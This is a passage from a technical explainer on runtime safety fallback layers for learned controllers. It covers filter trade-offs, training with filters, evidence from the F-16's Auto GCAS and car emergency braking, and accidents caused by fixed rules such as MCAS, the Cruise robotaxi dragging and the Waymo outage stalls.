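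Let *α* be the probability that the gate admits the action on the wet road, where it is bad. Let *β* be the probability that it fails to admit the action on the dry road, where it is fine. Finally, let *δ* measure how distinguishable the roads are. It is the largest difference between the two roads in the probability of any set of sensor readings, from 0 if the readings are equally likely on both roads to 1 if the sensors always tell the roads apart. Then

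*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

The proof relies on the gate's decision depending only on the readings and perhaps some random choices of its own. Its probability of admitting the action can therefore differ by at most *δ* between the roads. Suppose the designers allow a risk of 0.05 and *δ* is 0.10. The gate can then admit the action at most 5% of the time on the wet road, and so at most 15% of the time on the dry one, where it blocks a good action at least 85% of the time.

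If the sensors respond identically to the two roads, the upper limit on *δ* stays at zero no matter how many measurements the gate uses. If they respond differently, more measurements can raise the limit, which grows with the square root of the number of measurements in one standard model of noisy sensors.

The same inequality applies to new situations that resemble familiar ones. Suppose a gate admits "hold speed" 95% of the time on ordinary damp asphalt, where the action is safe. If clear ice then covers the road and the readings are nearly the same, with *δ* again at 0.10, the gate will wrongly admit the action with probability at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. A low error rate in earlier tests does not rule out this failure if those tests never included ice.

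Wan and colleagues describe several ways to operate safely without telling the two situations apart. Designers can rule out the dangerous one in advance, for instance by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather. The gate can admit only actions that are safe in both, such as driving slowly enough to stop on ice. If no such action exists, the backup has to take over, and it must work in either situation. Designers can also knowingly accept some risk, but then they lose the strict guarantee.

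### The cost of caution

A gate also blocks good actions when engineers underestimate what the backup can do. Jäger and colleagues' robot had to follow both left and right bends, and its backup could recover from different positions on each. Only a small region of positions is recoverable on every bend. Their monitor therefore estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses the larger region for that curvature. This interrupts the policy less often, but the monitor has to estimate the curvature correctly.

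Zhang and colleagues measured how much caution reduced the performance of a simulated humanoid walking near forbidden zones. The barrier filters in the table used a simplified model of the robot, and a smaller *α* made them more cautious.

| Filter | Episodes without entering a zone | Task reward, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 100% |
| Barrier filter, *α* = 0 | 99.95% | 86% |
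| Barrier filter, *α* = 1 | 99.71% | 97% |
| Barrier filter, *α* = 5 | 94.80% | 98% |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 97% |

The learned filter was as safe as the most cautious barrier filter and lost much less reward. It was only slightly safer than the barrier filter with *α* at 1, failing in two of 4,096 episodes against 12. The comparison also favours the learned filter because its policy was trained with it, while the barrier filters corrected a policy trained without one.

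A policy trained without its filter can also cause chatter, in which the policy keeps outputting the same blocked action and the filter keeps correcting it. This wears out the motors. Jäger and colleagues' robot has separate thresholds for taking and returning control, as the pendulum did. During a recovery, one backup can hand over only to another that recovers faster, so the handovers must end.

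### Safe actions that ruin the mission

A gate that checks only for collisions can let a vehicle drive safely into a situation where it can no longer complete its task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal on a limited fuel budget. They then injected faults into the high-level commands, making a car skip a checkpoint or take too long a route, for example. A Simplex layer that monitored driving safety detected none of these faults, since skipping a checkpoint needn't endanger anyone.

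Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the car unsafe or unable to finish its mission. Over 108 runs, it raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. In a test of 36 runs where a learned policy chose the commands, the monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%, while it was 25% with the Simplex layer.

The success rate rose from 52% when the monitor predicted one step ahead to 72% when it predicted four, with almost no improvement after that. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how many steps ahead it predicted.

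Better detection did not make up for a weak backup. In all 30 runs that still failed, the backup had taken over but could not rescue the mission. It could only follow the lane and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. The test also favored the new monitor, because the injected faults were of the kinds it checks for. A gate that enforces the mission also needs revising whenever the mission changes, unlike a gate that only prevents collisions.

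### Training with the filter on

Separation means a new policy won't make the machine less safe, but the policy may still perform badly behind the old gate. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated four-legged robots that raced to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained a policy to play the game with the filter on.

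This policy won 76.5% of its games, while policies trained by four other methods without the filter won between 37% and 56%. Adding the same filter to those four after training made them safer by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than 7 points. In a second contest, between an attacker and a defender, adding the filter cut the strongest rival policy's win rate from 68% to 46% without making that policy safer. Wu and colleagues think this happened because the policies trained without the filter kept proposing actions that it had to block. Even the policy that had trained with the filter broke a safety rule in 10% of its games in the first contest.

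Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated driving task. The policy's average reward was 19.2 when trained with the filter and 9.0 when trained without it.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter doesn't have to hold a policy back during training, although many researchers have worried that filters do. A perfect filter blocks every action that would make a future failure unavoidable and leaves every other action unchanged. The best safe policy never proposes a blocked action, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without. No policy behind the filter can do better, because it can carry out only safe actions. Training that finds the best policy behind the filter has therefore found the best safe policy too.

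Oh and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a simulated car. Before each action, one of their filters ran a simulation to check whether the backup could still bring the car to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of policies trained without a filter. On the task of driving fast around a circle between walls, it also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes. But this car is an easy case because it is safe once it stops, and the same check would be much harder to build for a humanoid.

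*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) makes the case against filtering during training. Suppose the best action is 0.5 and the filter changes anything above 1 to 1. Proposals of 1.5, 3 and 50 then all produce the same movement and reward, which the paper calls action aliasing. The learning algorithm gets no signal that 1.5 is closer to the best action than 50, so it may never return to 0.5.

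Engineers can include the filter in training either as part of the outside world or as the final layer of the policy. In theory, the best achievable performance is the same. In tests with one common algorithm, though, several training runs failed to learn when the filter was part of the policy, and performance was clearly worse on three of the four tasks. Penalizing proposals that the filter has to change can restore the missing training signal. This helped in most of the tests, but with another algorithm it slightly hurt performance on a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles.

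These findings are consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best policy that training could find. Markgraf and colleagues show why training may not find it. The theorem also doesn't support using an overcautious filter, because if the filter forbids the best safe behaviour, training with the filter in place can't restore it.

### Dependence on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter may stop working without it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained it in four ways and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

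| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than the one that had trained with no protection. Like the shielded robot at the top of the stairs, it had little reason to stop proposing dangerous moves. The safety reward discouraged such moves by penalising proposals that broke the barrier condition or differed from what the filter would allow.

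*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concluded more broadly that training with a fallback layer always carries some risk of dependence. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) counters that dependence isn't a problem if the filter stays on after training. That is reasonable as long as the filter keeps working, but if it fails, a dependent policy will probably propose actions that only the filter was making safe. Training with both the filter and the safety reward reduced this danger in Yang and colleagues' test, but switching the filter off still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

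## What have fallback layers prevented in practice?

The best field evidence comes from two fixed layers that back up human operators: the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) and automatic emergency braking in cars. Tests with learned controllers on real machines are fewer and much smaller.

### A last-second pull-up

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity, which drained the blood from the student's brain. Within seconds the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, kept radioing the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off. Only the head-up display recording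 later showed that Auto GCAS had started the recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, apparently describing the same incident, adds that the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with an onboard digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, and the pilot can override it.

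A rough calculation shows how late it can wait. If an aircraft flies at a steady speed *v* in a dive of angle *γ*, a pull-up at *n* g with the wings level costs it a height of

(*v*²/*g*) · ln((*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second (720 km/h), in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up costs about 290 metres. If the roll takes a second, the aircraft loses another 140 metres first. The last moment to act is therefore about 430 metres above the ground. The designers' 1.5-second margin, described earlier, allows a start at up to about 640 metres.

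If an aircraft is still diving at that height, that is evidence of a problem with the pilot, which the terrain map alone can't provide. An earlier trigger would activate during many intentional dives, such as those made to attack a target on the ground. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, described needless alarms as the main limitation of the technology at the time, because pilots soon learned to ignore them.

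Waiting until the last possible moment to start a recovery also leaves no spare time for errors. In the example, a map that shows the ground 50 metres too low reduces the time available by about a third of a second.

The three requirements for the system, in order of priority, are more specific than their short names suggest:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
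2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while pilots fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat or fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.* It must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

With this order, the designers should prefer a system that misses an occasional crash to one that causes crashes of its own.

### Counting the pilots

The Air Force Research Laboratory finished testing the system in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the test pilots must have provoked them. If the recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.18%. The tests are good evidence that the recovery works once it starts, but they can't show how often it would start needlessly in years of ordinary flying.

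The system entered service in late 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated. Both mention work on the F-35 fighter in 2019, but the text around Lockheed Martin's count refers to June 2019 as the future, so the total by late 2026 may well be higher. Two rescues happened over Nevada in January and July 2020, after the pilots lost consciousness, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

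When the system pulls an unconscious pilot out of a steep dive, there is little doubt that it prevented a crash, but it is hard to measure the overall benefit from a list of such cases. Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel and pilot physician, had a similar problem in 2003 when he reviewed the project, which the Air Force had halted even though the system had been working since the early 1990s. The accident study he received lacked the flying hours needed to calculate rates. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or couldn't react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

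The published counts of saves have no denominators either. To measure the benefit, researchers would need the rate of ground collisions per flying hour with and without the system, and the number of needless recoveries. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so if the figure is right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. But the 98% figure describes what the system can do, and the laboratory's page gives no before-and-after crash rate to support it.

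Based on past accident rates, the Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The count of lives saved has already passed 10. The forecast may have been cautious, or some of the pilots counted might have recovered without the system. Mapes estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. The US military evidently finds the record persuasive. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and in September 2026 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Navy would install it on two more types of aircraft.

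### Half as many rear-end crashes

Data on emergency braking include the denominators that are missing for Auto GCAS. An emergency braking system monitors the road ahead, usually with a camera or radar, and brakes if a collision is imminent. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the partnership and analyses the data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines police reports from 16 states with equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers, covering model years 2015 to 2023.

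Comparing the crash totals of cars with and without the system would be misleading, because one group might simply drive more. The researchers therefore used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They assumed that emergency braking affects how often a car hits the vehicle in front but not how often another vehicle hits it from behind, so the second number can stand in for time spent in traffic. If *S* is the number of cars that struck another from behind and *C* the number that were themselves struck, then

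reduction = 1 − (*S*/*C* with the system) ÷ (*S*/*C* without it).

Suppose cars without the system strike others 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it strike others 51 times for every 100 times they are struck. The reduction is 49%. The researchers also adjusted for driver age, weather, speed limit, alcohol and other factors, and got the following results.

| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
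|---|---|---|
| All front-to-rear | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, any reported injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

A reduction in injury crashes can mean that a crash never happened or that it happened at a lower speed and hurt nobody. We can't tell these apart from the data. PARTS suggests that the systems may have a smaller effect on the worst front-to-rear crashes because those crashes involve very high speeds and impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle.

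This method can make a fallback layer look better than it is. If emergency braking sometimes stops a car for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, *C* goes up, and so does the system's estimated benefit. The distortion is probably small. If cars with the system were struck 5% more often because of it, a true reduction of about 47% would look like 49%. A second study design avoids the problem by measuring exposure by each vehicle's mileage. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, that method gave a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. The agreement supports the estimate for rear-end collisions that the system prevents, but it doesn't measure the harm from false braking.

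The estimates also describe cars built with the system, whether or not it was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched it off, the working system is more effective than the figures suggest. But the 49% includes the effect of forward collision warnings, which every car in the study with automatic braking also had. Some crashes must have been prevented because the alarm sounded and the driver braked. A learned policy would get no benefit from an alarm that it wasn't built to use.

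Newer systems reduced all front-to-rear crashes by more, 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017. The systems did worse in bad weather and on poor road surfaces, as expected for a layer that has to detect the obstacle and time its braking.

Even a good emergency braking system prevents only about half of these crashes, far below the 98% that the Air Force Research Laboratory gives for Auto GCAS. The two figures measure different things, but the car's task is also harder. The aircraft has to avoid ground that is stationary and already mapped, whereas a car has to detect moving obstacles with its own sensors and stop on a surface whose grip may be unknown.

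### The American braking rule

Nearly all new light vehicles in the US already have some form of emergency braking, so regulators adopted a safety standard in May 2024 to require better performance from new passenger cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 when a collision with a pedestrian is. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

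Carmakers objected, and their trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since the following month. The deadline for most manufacturers is still September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The change is not final, despite the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

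NHTSA wants the delay because early tests found that 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found it especially odd that the same government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking. The field data partly support both sides, because existing systems already prevent a great many rear-end crashes, but their small benefit for pedestrians suggests that they are some way from the required performance.

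### A different kind of operator

Only part of this evidence clearly carries over to a learned policy. Once Auto GCAS has taken over, the pull-up doesn't depend on who was flying, so the 1,670 successful recoveries are also useful evidence for an aircraft flown by a neural network. But the monitor's 1.5-second criterion comes from the habits of human pilots. A learned policy might routinely and safely fly closer to the ground than a person would, in which case the same setting would keep interrupting it.

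Human operators also fail in ways that a separate monitor is well suited to catching. When a pilot faints, the navigation system keeps working, and when a driver looks at a phone, the radar still detects the car ahead. A neural network, by contrast, can misread an unfamiliar scene and issue a confident, wrong command, and an emergency brake that uses the same camera images may misread them too. Human lapses also happen to different drivers at different times, whereas every car with the same version of a policy may make the same mistake at the same junction.

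*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The paper still treats such layers as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks directly. That judgement is sensible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments with learned controllers.

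### The pendulum and the rover

Nesti and colleagues tested their Simplex design on two real machines. In the first test, described earlier, the backup kept a balancing rod from falling after a push. The second machine was a small wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns, avoiding the walls and a few obstacles.

The rover's policy was a neural network trained in simulation. It received three distances from a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and returned a speed and a turning rate. The rover used a camera to detect a printed code marking the end of the course. The monitor and backup used only the lidar, because its distances are more reliable than those from a camera and don't need a learned component to interpret them. Since the policy used the same lidar, a fault in it could have given all three wrong distances.

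The fallback layer divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the innermost zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers chose the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so a different floor would need new tests. They made the side zones smaller than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger side zones would have caused many needless stops.

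The fallback rarely had to intervene in ordinary driving. The policy's top speed was 1 metre per second, so the two outer zones could never slow the rover down, and the rover finished the paper's sample run without a safety stop. The researchers therefore created two emergencies.

First, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The layer triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar scans. At the policy's top speed, the rover travels up to 10 centimetres in that time before it starts to brake.

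Then the researchers simulated an attack by doubling the policy's commands, which allowed speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. Each time the rover came too close to a wall, the zones limited its speed without replacing the policy. The rover completed the course without a safety stop.

On the pendulum, calculating the danger index took less than half a microsecond, while running the neural network and passing its output between the two isolated parts of the computer took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The isolation also used one processor core for the pendulum and two for the rover, and the rover's sensors and motors needed separate connections to the two parts. Nesti and colleagues had to rework the communication between the parts several times before it was fast and reliable.

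These demonstrations, each on a single machine, show that a fallback can run beside a neural network on one small computer and act in time, which wasn't obvious given the pendulum's tight timing. But the researchers published sample runs, without a success rate or matching runs with the fallback off. Most existing comparisons, such as Zhang and colleagues' tests of a humanoid near forbidden zones, come from simulation, where a collision damages nothing and researchers can repeat it thousands of times.

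### Learned pilots in a real F-16

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates, comes closer to a serious test. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, reports that the aircraft made more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026 in a US military research programme on AI in air combat. In one series, AI agents flew against a human-piloted F-16 at distances down to 2,000 feet. In another test, an agent evaded a simulated missile. Safety pilots were on board and, according to the article, never had to use the switch that disengages the AI.

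If that is right, it is encouraging, but zero disengagements in 60 flights is compatible with a true rate of about one in 20 flights. The switch was also a human fallback, and a safety pilot might leave it alone because the agent flew well or because automatic limits had already corrected its mistakes.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about later work on an automatic safety filter for the same aircraft. The filter is based on control barrier functions, the method that slowed the car gradually in the earlier braking example. To learn how much such a filter contributes beneath a learned pilot, engineers would have to record every command it changed. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing fallback layers by how often, when and how strongly they act, and by how much freedom they leave the main controller.

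## When do fixed fallback rules cause harm?

A fixed rule gives the same response every time its trigger appears. It does harm when the trigger appears without the danger the rule was meant for, or when the response doesn't suit the danger, as with the brakes that came on too late on the wet road. In most of the accidents below, the software did what its designers intended.

### One faulty sensor

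The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), this made it easier for a pilot to pull the nose up too far. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle got too high. Like a fallback layer, MCAS changed the pilot's command near a limit.

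The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that vane read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots could stop each push with switches on the control wheel, but a few seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, one vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. MCAS acted on the faulty vane's reading, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

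Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem quickly and correct it. But the bad reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, so they had several apparent emergencies to sort out at once. Pilots could stop the system by cutting power to the tail's electric motor. Another crew did this when the same aircraft had the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand.

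When US regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, they required MCAS to compare the two vanes and do nothing if their readings differ by more than a few degrees. MCAS may push the nose down only once for each high reading, and the pilots must always be able to counter it by pulling back on the controls.

If each vane reads dangerously high on one flight in 100,000, a system that relies on a single vane misfires that often. A system that acts only when both vanes agree misfires on one flight in 10 billion, provided the vanes fail independently. It also switches itself off on about one flight in 50,000, when the vanes disagree. Ice or a maintenance mistake that affects both vanes would make the true misfire rate much higher.

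Switching MCAS off when its two sensors disagree is acceptable because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it. If an aircraft needed such a system all the time, two sensors wouldn't be enough, since a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

One line of ordinary code would have flagged 75 degrees as a nonsensical reading for an airliner climbing away from a runway, though a learned monitor might have flagged it too. The aircraft already had a second sensor to compare against. Limiting the number of pushes matters just as much, because it restricts the damage from faults that nobody thought of.

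### A collision the car misread

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

A human-driven Nissan had first hit the woman as she crossed against the signal and thrown her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her.

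The software's response depended on where the collision had occurred. The car was to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but pull over and stop in the outermost lane after a side collision, which the software rated as less severe. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, and because the leg was bent out towards the next lane, the software located her at the side of the car.

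A mapping error made the first error worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the rule for side collisions should have let it stay there. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled on its map, so the car drove on to find a better place to stop.

A cruder fallback stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. This mismatch triggered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, and stopping took another three seconds. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel check detected only that the car wasn't moving as commanded, and had no information about people or collisions.

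Engineers call the state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term is misleading, because the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another accident, but it is terrible when a person is under the car. The response then occurs in the wrong situation, like the calf reflex that fires in the wrong part of a step after a spinal injury.

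Better sensing would have helped, but it is hard to provide because a car's body blocks its sensors' view of the ground beneath it. The lidar data from this collision also looked much like data from a side collision, so the earlier limit on partial observation applies to any rule that uses only the lidars. A side camera, however, showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were.

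Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. A learned model might eventually acquire this judgement, but collisions like this one are rare in any training data, and the car's existing software had already lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her.

When responding to a collision, the car already treated anything it hit other than a motor vehicle as a possible person. It could therefore have followed a better rule and stayed still after any such collision until someone had checked. Remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified even if it held up traffic, and suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking streets may have led designers to decide against waiting.

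Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because a subsystem could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). The remedy was a software update.

### When stopping isn't safe

Waiting for a remote assistant works only if one is free. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice before it moves, and so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

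According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) account of a city hearing in March 2026, over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power outage. The count of 1,500 may include cars that stalled more than once, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000.

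Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, but too many cars asked for help at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If requests arrive at 10 a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and a car that joins it after 20 minutes waits 10 minutes for an answer. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car.

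The power cut was a common-cause failure. It made cars need help everywhere at once, which overwhelmed the people who were supposed to provide it. According to Axios, it also knocked out mobile phone networks, which remote help depends on. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately.

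After the power cut, Waymo changed the rule. Better sensors would have made little difference, since the cars could already recognise a dark signal. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and it now began to give the cars information about outages so that they could cross "more decisively". A rule that took the queue of confirmation requests into account would also help. If answers are taking several minutes, a car could pull in at the kerb before the junction and ask from there. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over, but by then many were already blocking traffic.

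The Cruise car moved after a collision when it should have stayed put, and the Waymo cars stayed stopped at dark traffic lights they should have crossed. A rule about stopping need not make either mistake, because the evidence differs between the two situations. After a collision, the car has specific evidence that moving could hurt someone. At a dark traffic light it has no such evidence, and it can make crossing safer by slowing down and looking.

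The usual emergency stop on a factory robot cuts the power, but a humanoid without power falls over. If it falls like a stiff rod of length *L*, its head hits the ground at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second (25 km/h), which is faster than if the head had dropped straight down from the same height. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and change these numbers, but the fall could still injure someone nearby.

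Existing safety standards don't cover this hazard well. According to a proposal published by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is therefore writing a new standard, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which the committee's members comment on the text. Work on a parallel European version began in January 2026, according to its German listing, DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

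Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says that work on the standard began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline, so it should be finished around the middle of 2028. Even then it will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or on a pavement.

Until then, manufacturers have to choose their own safe state. One option is to keep the power on for a second or two while the robot crouches or kneels, then cut it. This is better than cutting the power at once, but it needs a balance controller that still works after something has gone wrong. If the fault is in that controller, the robot needs a second, independent one, or everybody has to stay further away than the robot is tall.

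### Ten false alarms for every real one

Because emergencies are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a monitor checks for danger over and over, and one check in a million coincides with a true emergency. The monitor catches 99% of emergencies and wrongly raises an alarm in one safe check out of 100,000. In 100 million checks there will be 100 emergencies, of which it catches 99. There will also be almost 100 million safe checks, which produce about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

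99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Whether the monitor should intervene depends on how much harm an intervention avoids in a true emergency (*H*) and how much it causes in a false one (*C*). Over those 100 million checks, interventions avoid 99*H* and cause 1,000*C*, so they reduce total harm only if *H* is more than about ten times *C*. *H* excludes harm that the policy would have avoided by itself. If the policy would have braked in time in half of the emergencies, the average *H* is half as large.

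The same arithmetic gives very different answers when the numbers change.

| Emergencies | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 check in a million | 1 safe check in 100,000 | 9% | 10 × *C* |
| 1 check in a million | 1 safe check in a million | 50% | 1 × *C* |
| 1 check in 10 million | 1 safe check in 100,000 | 1% | 101 × *C* |
| 1 check in 10 million | 1 safe check in a million | 9% | 10 × *C* |

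The third row matters for learned policies. If a new version of the policy gets into trouble a tenth as often, an unchanged monitor has a tenth as many chances to help but raises about as many false alarms. A fallback that helped a mediocre policy can therefore do more harm than good with an excellent one, unless its false alarms also fall.

For a braking system, *C* is mainly the risk that the vehicle behind runs into the car, so it is high in dense traffic and close to zero on an empty road. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 robotaxis because their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which is when *C* is highest, according to the recall record *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Better predictions of what an approaching vehicle will do would reduce such errors. Braking more gently at first would reduce the harm they cause, as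 would checking for traffic behind before braking hard for a doubtful obstacle ahead.

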